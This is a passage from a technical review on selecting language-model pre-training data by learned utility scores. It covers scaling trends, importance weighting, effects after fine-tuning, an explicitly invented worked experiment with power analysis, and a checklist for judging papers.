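The estimate also extends the trend by a factor of more than a billion in compute, starting from a crossing point of roughly $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations for the 1-billion-parameter model on the largest pool. If the true line were 10 percent steeper than the fitted line, the extrapolated crossing point would require about eight times as much compute. Some of the fitted points were themselves extrapolated from runs that ended before the crossing.

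None of the five filters uses a learned utility score, and the estimate of $10^{30}$ covers only RefinedWeb. The models also had no later training. Mohri and colleagues compared only two ways of treating a rejected page: dropping it or giving it the same weight as any other page. They did not test keeping every page and training more often on the high scorers, which a developer with plenty of compute could do and which might beat both.

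### How much to keep as compute grows

There is stronger evidence for the milder claim that developers should keep a larger share of the pool as compute grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the BETR paper, trained models on the top 3, 10, 30 and 100 percent of two pools: Nemotron-CC, which includes machine-rewritten pages, and DCLM-RefinedWeb, which consists of lightly filtered web pages. For each pool, it fitted a formula for the best percentage to keep, $F$, as a function of training compute $C$. The last row of the table extends each formula to the point where it reaches 100 percent.

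| | Nemotron-CC | DCLM-RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted formula | $F = 4 \times 10^{-5}\, C^{0.25}$ | $F = 6 \times 10^{-3}\, C^{0.14}$ |
| Best share at $10^{20}$ operations | 4% | 4% |
| Best share at $10^{23}$ operations | 22% | 10% |
| Compute at which filtering would stop | $4 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{30}$ |

The estimates for the two pools agree at $10^{20}$ operations, but the amount of compute at which to stop filtering differs by a factor of more than 30,000. The figure for DCLM-RefinedWeb is close to Mohri and colleagues' estimate, but this is probably a coincidence, because that pool had already been through RefinedWeb's filters and the BETR researchers assumed an endless supply of new text. Most of their runs used less than $10^{22}$ operations, and they warn that a different formula might fit better as the share of data kept approaches 100 percent.

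Model size seems to account for much of the trend. With the model fixed at 6.6 billion parameters and only the length of training increasing, the exponent on Nemotron-CC fell from 0.25 to 0.13. The best share rose from 3 to 10 percent but didn't reach 30 percent below $10^{24}$ operations. This is consistent with the matrix calculation, in which capacity determines whether junk does harm.

BETR's lead over unfiltered text also narrowed with longer training. With 7 billion parameters and DCLM-RefinedWeb as the pool, the model trained on text selected for ten benchmarks scored 62.3 percent on them after 140 billion tokens, 6.3 points more than the unfiltered model. After 1.4 trillion tokens, the lead was 3.2 points. MMLU alone accounts for more than 40 percent of the narrowing. The unfiltered model was barely above chance on MMLU after the shorter run and scored 54.6 percent after the longer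 one. The rest of the narrowing could occur even if selection still reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by the same proportion, because scores rise more slowly later in training.

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that the best filter depends on the compute budget. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on a pool of 128 million pairs. A popular filter kept the 10 percent of pairs whose image and caption were most similar. After processing 128 million pairs, including repeats, the model trained on the filtered data scored 7.5 points higher on average across 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million, the model trained on the unfiltered pool scored higher. By then, the filtered run had used each of its pairs about 35 times, and the unfiltered run three or four times.

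To predict such reversals, Goyal and colleagues assume that error falls as a power of the number of examples processed. They let the exponent shrink each time the model sees the same example again:

$$b_{k+1} = b \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

Here $b$ is the exponent for new examples, $b_{k+1}$ is the exponent after $k$ earlier viewings, and $\tau$ is the number of repeats that halves the exponent. Good examples start with a stronger exponent but lose value faster in a filtered pool, because training repeats them more often. The point at which their advantage reverses may differ for other pool sizes. CLIP learns by comparing pairs with one another, and a pool ten times larger allows a hundred times as many comparisons, so repeats might take longer to lose their value.

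Repetition explains the reversal in the CLIP experiments but not the trend in the BETR experiments, where models trained on each document at most once. So there are two separate reasons to filter less as compute grows: good text runs out, and larger models can make better use of poor text. If an experiment scales up a training run on selected data without retuning the selector's strictness, either effect could look like a failure of the utility scores.

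### When weights stop mattering

Reweighting can also lose its effect with longer training, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the text. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained neural networks to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the 10,000 training images, the weights had no clear relationship to that number.

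On average, 82 percent of 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78 percent of models that differed only in random seed. The first figure is somewhat inflated because each of the 17 predictions was a majority vote of nine runs. Even so, the weights had little lasting influence on which images the models labelled as cats.

The reason is that these networks could classify every training image correctly. The margin $m$ measures how firmly a network favours the right label, and once $m$ is large, an example with weight $w$ contributes a loss of about

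$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$$

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by $\ln 256 \approx 5.5$. This is a large change when margins are around 5. But a network that already gets everything right can keep lowering its loss by increasing all its margins, and once they reach 100, a shift of 5.5 hardly matters.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that if a linear classifier can separate two classes perfectly, training approaches the same boundary whatever weights the examples are given, as long as all the weights are positive. The weights affect only how quickly it gets there. The paper's bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound. The weights could therefore still matter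 in any run of realistic length, even though they make no difference in the limit.

If no boundary separates the classes, the weights affect the final solution. Single-pass pre-training is much closer to this case. The same few words can be followed by different tokens in different documents, so a model can't give every correct token a probability of one unless it memorises the documents, which it has little chance to do in one pass. The best predictions are therefore probabilities between zero and one, and as the earlier calculation showed, these can depend on the weights.

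Weight decay should also help preserve the effect. In the cat and dog experiments, L2 regularisation, a similar penalty on large parameters, preserved some of the influence of the weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

The effect of weighting documents is more likely to fade when a large model passes over a small dataset dozens of times and begins to memorise it. Dropping documents is different, because the model can't memorise a document it never sees. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the images of one class instead of giving them a lower weight, the effect lasted. If training has to repeat its data, selecting documents may therefore have a more lasting effect than keeping them all and reweighting them.

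### After instruction tuning

Even if a difference survives more pre-training, instruction tuning might remove it. Fan and Jaggi tested this with their 720-million-parameter models, using the DAiSy runs with the educational target. They tuned each model for five epochs, or passes, on Tulu 3, a public collection of requests and answers, and ended each epoch with a decay branch.

They tested the resulting models on seven benchmarks, presenting the questions both as plain text, as before tuning, and as a user's message in a chat. The table gives each run's best result over the five epochs, in percent. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a limit on length.

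| Pre-training data | Plain text | Chat format | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random FineWeb | 49.0 | 46.6 | 35.9 |
| Random FineWeb-Edu | 53.0 | 50.4 | 34.9 |
| DAiSy, window of 4 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 36.8 |
| DAiSy, window of 16 | 51.9 | 50.8 | 37.3 |
| DAiSy, window of 64 | 52.7 | 51.2 | 36.8 |

In the chat format, every DAiSy model scored 2.0 to 4.8 points higher than the random FineWeb baseline after every epoch. This is the best evidence that the benefits of a learned selector can survive fine-tuning. IFEval scores were similar for all five runs, so the models seem to have learned to follow instructions mostly from the tuning data.

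The results with plain text are weaker. DAiSy's lead fell from 5.0 points before tuning to 3.9 after five epochs with a window of 16, and from roughly 5.5 to 2.4 with a window of 64. The model with a window of 4 was 8 points ahead of the baseline on ARC-Easy before tuning, but its best score afterwards was 4.5 points behind. It was still 3 points ahead on average in the chat format, so it may have become worse at handling plain questions without losing much knowledge. Testing in only one format could have made the conclusion too favourable or too unfavourable.

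As before tuning, the ready-made educational filter did about as well as DAiSy. The model trained on random FineWeb-Edu pages had the best average with plain text, and the two stricter DAiSy runs beat it by only 0.4 and 0.8 points in the chat format. These small leads are weak evidence that DAiSy is better than the filter, because each condition had only one run and fine-tuning can change the order of nearly equal models, as the *MaP* experiments showed.

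Fan and Jaggi tested whether the gains lasted but not whether the weaknesses did. They left out LAMBADA, the benchmark on which the stricter DAiSy models had fallen furthest behind the baseline, because it tests next-word prediction rather than reasoning. They also don't report loss on general web text after tuning, so it is unclear whether tuning makes up for what the selected models had failed to learn.

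Five epochs may also be too many for a realistic comparison. Loss on held-out Tulu text was lowest after two or three epochs and then rose. Loss on educational and benchmark text rose with every epoch, which means the models were forgetting some of their pre-training.

### Other kinds of later training

The amount of fine-tuning may also matter. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (2026) cites Akter and colleagues (2025), who found that high-quality pre-training data can give a model abilities that appear only after later training, but that a larger set of fine-tuning data can remove the benefits. Researchers could therefore miss a real difference if they compare two models only before fine-tuning or only after a great deal of it.

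Reinforcement learning could widen a difference between models. It makes rewarded answers more likely, but a model has to produce such an answer before it can learn from it. If training allows 16 attempts at each problem, a model that succeeds on 2 percent of attempts will solve about 28 percent of the problems, as in the Pass@16 example, while one that succeeds on 0.2 percent will solve only about 3 percent. The first model has about nine times as many problems to learn from, although the two models' accuracy before reinforcement learning differed by less than two percentage points. This assumes all the problems are equally hard, and the effect could be smaller if the second model learned to solve them during fine-tuning.

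Many developers also add a stage of training on curated text, often called mid-training, between pre-training and instruction tuning. Mid-training makes it harder for a selector to beat the random baseline, because the baseline also gets much of the good text that the selector would have found. If the baseline catches up, the developer could have saved the compute used for scoring.

The BETR paper doesn't test whether its gains survive later training, although it cites earlier work suggesting that such gains usually do. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) provides a design for a fuller test. It pre-trained one model without reasoning data and three with different sets of it, fine-tuned the models on reasoning data of varying quality and diversity, and then applied reinforcement learning. A study of utility scores could replace the reasoning data with selected and random text from one pool, and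 measure the loss profile as well as accuracy after every stage. That would show at which stage any difference disappears, and whether the weaknesses of the model trained on selected text disappear along with its strengths.

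## A complete test, worked through with numbers

Suppose a team claims that selecting pre-training data by a learned utility score changes what a 400-million-parameter model learns, beyond making it learn faster. The experiment below and all its results are invented, but the size, cost and noise are close to those of real runs.

### The design and its budget

The team trains every model on 8 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark for comparing training sets, uses almost the same scale for its smallest models, with 412 million parameters and 8.2 billion tokens. Across ten ways of preparing data, scores at this scale had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 7 billion parameters. Small runs are therefore a useful guide to larger ones, although some rankings change with size. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026), which selects web pages by their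 position in the network of links, still uses this scale alongside a larger one.

DataComp-LM supplies 469 billion tokens of uncleaned web text for models of this size. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) kept about an eighth of a similar collection after cleaning and deduplication, and the same fraction here would leave about 59 billion tokens. A selector that keeps one token in five needs 40 billion candidate tokens, which this pool can supply without repeating a document.

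The selector works like DAiSy and aims at highly educational web pages. The team trains five arms: the selected arm and the four controls described earlier (random, matched random, permuted scores and reshuffled selection).

Each arm has three seeds, each with a fresh draw from the pool. Three is a small number, but *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that pre-training comparisons of models with a billion or more parameters often use a single run per method.

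The main runs keep a constant learning rate through 8 billion tokens, so the team can extend them later. Branches from these runs start at 1.2, 3.2 and 7.2 billion tokens and decay the learning rate over 0.8 billion tokens, which gives finished models at 2, 4 and 8 billion. The random and selected arms each get two more runs, one at half the learning rate and one at double, with the decay in the last 0.8 billion tokens.

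By the rule $C \approx 6ND$, one run takes $6 \times (4 \times 10^8) \times (8 \times 10^9) = 1.92 \times 10^{19}$ operations.

| Part of the experiment | Number | Tokens each | Operations in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs (5 arms, 3 seeds) | 15 | 8 billion | $2.88 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Extra learning rates (2 arms, 2 rates) | 4 | 8 billion | $0.77 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Decay branches (3 per main run) | 45 | 0.8 billion | $0.86 \times 10^{20}$ |
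| Total | | | $4.51 \times 10^{20}$ |

At $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, that is about 310 GPU-hours. This speed is optimistic for such a small model. In DataComp-LM, a run of $2.0 \times 10^{19}$ operations takes 26 hours on an H100 GPU, which works out to about half that speed, so the team should expect to use nearly 600 GPU-hours.

Scoring adds between 3 and 4 percent to the total compute. Computing embeddings for the whole cleaned pool takes about half as much compute as one main run, and the selector adds about 6 percent to each run that uses it.

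### What the team fixes in advance

Before training, the team publishes its hypotheses and analysis plan, a practice called preregistration. Otherwise it could look through dozens of comparisons afterwards and report whichever came out best. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), a set of reinforcement learning experiments, also fixed beforehand how to interpret each possible outcome. Its plans were kept in the project's own files, so outsiders can't easily check when they were written, as they could with a dated public copy.

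The plan fixes the following:

- The target set is 700 web pages that a classifier has rated as highly educational.
- The held-out text consists of educational pages, general web pages and fiction. None of it appears in the target set or the training data.
- The benchmarks include science questions, which resemble the target, and tests of everyday reasoning and last-word prediction, which don't.
- The primary measure is the selected model's loss on educational pages, minus the loss the random arm would have there at the same general web loss.
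- The smallest difference that counts is 0.02 nats.
- Four secondary comparisons share a correction for multiple testing.

The primary measure uses loss because it is much less noisy than benchmark scores. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) trained a 125-million-parameter model three times on each of several datasets. Random data gave a lower validation loss than data from a quality classifier, by more than 200 times the standard deviation between random runs. The average scores for the same two datasets on 22 benchmark tasks were almost identical. The validation text came from the pool, which favours random data, but loss was still far more precise than the benchmark scores.

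The threshold of 0.02 nats has to be large enough to matter and large enough to detect. Under Kaplan and colleagues' rule, reducing a loss of 3 nats by 0.02 takes about 14 percent more compute. To see whether it can detect that difference with three seeds, the team needs an estimate of the noise. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) reports losses of 2.4198 and 2.4257 for two seeds of a 374-million-parameter model, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.004. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 over five seeds of a smaller model. The team assumes 0.004 for a single run, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $0.004 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.0057$.

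Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, give a convenient formula for the smallest effect that an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting:

$$\text{smallest detectable effect} \approx \frac{2.9\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between two arms with the same seed, and $n$ is the number of seeds. Their own test of a change to the attention mechanism used eight seeds. Its arms shared their starting parameters and training text, so $\sigma$ was only about 0.002 nats, and the experiment could detect effects of about the same size. Arms that train on different documents have less in common, and the invented team assumes that pairing them by seed removes no noise.

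The factor of 2.9 is too small for three seeds, because three differences give a poor estimate of their own spread. Correcting for this raises the factor to about 5.4. The smallest detectable effect is then $5.4 \times 0.0057 / \sqrt{3} \approx 0.018$ nats, just below the threshold. To detect differences of 0.005 nats, the team would need many more seeds.

### The invented results

The table gives losses in nats for finished models, averaged over three seeds.

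| Arm | Tokens | Educational pages | General web | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4 billion | 3.050 | 3.070 | 3.420 |
| Random | 8 billion | 2.930 | 2.950 | 3.300 |
| Selected | 8 billion | 2.780 | 3.010 | 3.400 |
| Matched random | 8 billion | 2.850 | 2.975 | 3.350 |
| Reshuffled selection | 8 billion | 2.784 | 3.008 | 3.398 |
| Permuted scores | 8 billion | 2.931 | 2.952 | 3.302 |

For the loss-profile test, the team looks for the point in random training where the general web loss matches the selected model's, which is 3.010. This is halfway between the losses of the random models at 4 and 8 billion tokens. At that midpoint, the expected losses are 2.990 on educational pages and 3.360 on fiction. The selected model's losses are 2.780 and 3.400, so it is 0.210 nats better than expected on educational pages and 0.040 nats worse on fiction.

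The team repeats this calculation for each seed and gets educational gaps of −0.205, −0.209 and −0.216. Their mean is −0.210 and their standard deviation is 0.0056, so the standard error is $0.0056/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.0032$. With three seeds, a 95 percent interval extends 4.30 standard errors on each side of the mean. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) uses the same multiplier. The interval runs from −0.224 to −0.196, which is well below the threshold of −0.02.

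Linear interpolation introduces some error, but not enough to change this result. Between 4 and 8 billion tokens, the random arm's educational loss is never below 2.930, so the gap must be at least 0.15 nats. The fiction gap depends more on the shape of the curve. There is stronger evidence that selection hurts performance on fiction when both models have trained on the same number of tokens, because the selected model's loss is then 0.100 nats higher than the random model's.

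The team applies Holm's correction to the p-values from the secondary comparisons. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the arms were equal. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold.

| Comparison | Difference (nats) | 95% interval | p-value | Holm limit |
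|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected minus matched random, educational | −0.070 | −0.084 to −0.056 | 0.002 | 0.0125 |
| Selected minus value expected from random arm, fiction | +0.040 | +0.026 to +0.054 | 0.006 | 0.0167 |
| Selected minus reshuffled, educational | −0.004 | −0.019 to +0.011 | 0.37 | 0.025 |
| Permuted minus random, general web | +0.002 | −0.010 to +0.014 | 0.56 | 0.05 |

These intervals use only the three differences in each row. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) instead estimates noise from all its configurations together, which gives a margin of 0.0043 nats for 15 comparisons with only two seeds. This assumes that every configuration is equally noisy, but strict selection might change the noise.

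The selected arm's lead on educational pages changes little with the learning rate. It is 0.143 nats at half the usual rate, 0.150 at the usual rate, which the main runs used, and 0.156 at double. In both arms, the usual rate gives the lowest loss.

Selection changed what this model learned. No amount of training on randomly chosen data would give the selected model's losses, because a random run long enough to reach 2.780 on educational pages would have a general web loss below 2.950. Of the 0.150-nat gain on educational pages, 0.080 came from the mix of topics and lengths and 0.070 from choosing among similar documents, so the utility scores contributed something that topic weights could not. The order of the documents made little difference. The model became worse at fiction and general web text. This test does not show whether any of these effects would survive more training.

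### Three other outcomes

Suppose the matched random arm had reached 2.783 on educational pages, almost the same as the selected arm's 2.780. Selection would still have changed what the model learned, but the developer could have got the gain on educational pages by choosing data for its topic and length, without utility scores.

To conclude that the two arms are equal, the team has to show that the difference is smaller than 0.02 nats in either direction. A large p-value does not show this. The usual test requires the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference to lie between −0.02 and +0.02. With three seeds and the same noise as before, the interval would run from about −0.012 to +0.006, which is within that range. With two seeds, it would extend 0.025 nats on either side of the measured difference, so it would be too wide to fit no matter what that difference was. In a real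 comparison described in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026), two runs per method were too few to show that the methods were equal within 0.01. If the true difference was the observed 0.0056, a reliable test would have needed about 42 runs per method.

Wettig and colleagues ran a matched control of this kind for two quality classifiers, using 1-billion-parameter models. They drew documents at random, keeping the topic and format proportions of each classifier's selection. This reproduced 84 percent of the average benchmark gain from the FineWeb-Edu classifier but only 35 percent of the gain from the DCLM classifier. A control can reproduce most of the benchmark gain and still have a different loss profile. Selecting with the FineWeb-Edu classifier raised loss on held-out text by about 0.19 nats, while the matched mix raised it by only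 0.06.

If the selected model instead beat the random one on every kind of text, with losses of 2.829 on educational pages, 2.850 on general web text and 3.203 on fiction, the team would extend the random runs to 16 billion tokens. If those runs then reached losses of 2.830, 2.850 and 3.200, selection would have doubled the speed of learning without detectably changing what the model learned. The original claim would fail, although the selector might still be worth using.

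The extension takes $5.8 \times 10^{19}$ operations for three seeds, about 40 GPU-hours at the optimistic speed. Checking a larger saving requires a longer extension. For the 4.7-fold saving that Fan and Jaggi report on benchmark text, the random run would have to reach about 38 billion tokens. If the matching point falls between two finished models, the team can estimate it by drawing a straight line between them on a plot of log loss against log compute, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* does.

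Finally, the selected model might improve only on tasks that resemble the target. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* reports a result close to this for a filter that favours documents whose words are common in seven benchmarks. For 1.34-billion-parameter models trained on FineWeb-Edu, the filter raised the average score on those benchmarks by 2.7 points. On four other tasks the gain was 0.8 points, less than the random arm's standard deviation of 1.1 points across seeds.

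Such a result would rule out a general speed-up, but not leaked questions or practice with their style. In the study's leak check, described earlier, the filter kept 3.4 of its original 4.1 points on another pool. In the invented experiment, the team would also check the loss on ordinary educational pages. If the science benchmarks had improved but that loss had not, practice with the questions would be the more likely explanation.

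### A checklist for reading other papers

- Did the random baseline come from the same cleaned pool? If it came from a dirtier collection, cleaning alone may explain the gain.
- Is there a control with the same topics and document lengths? If uniform sampling is the only baseline, topic weights might have worked just as well.
- Are there results for text and tasks unlike the target? A single average can hide losses, and some "unseen" tasks closely resemble the targeted ones.
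- Did the researchers train the baseline for longer? If the selected model was ahead on everything and both runs stopped at the same token count, the paper can't rule out a pure speed-up.
- Did each arm have a chance to use its own best learning rate? A single shared rate is a warning sign when the lead is only about 0.01 nats.
- How many complete runs does each result average? Be wary of error bars that leave out most of the randomness. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated only the last 10 percent of a baseline run and found a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the repeats shared their starting parameters and the first 90 percent of training.
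- Is the difference large enough to matter? A paper may report statistical significance without saying what the gain is worth. Meng and colleagues report significant improvements over every baseline at several model sizes, but at 286 million parameters their lead over random data was 0.0004 bits per byte. By Kaplan and colleagues' rule, about 1 percent more compute would have the same effect.
- Does the compute total include scoring? Look for gains plotted only against training steps. In a table from Hao and colleagues, an earlier method called LESS scores 44.6 percent against 44.5 for random data, after using 39 times as much compute.
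- Did the researchers run the baselines themselves? Figures copied from an older paper may reflect different code or evaluation settings.
- If the paper says two methods are equal, how small a difference could it have detected? "No significant difference" between two pairs of runs is very weak evidence of equality.
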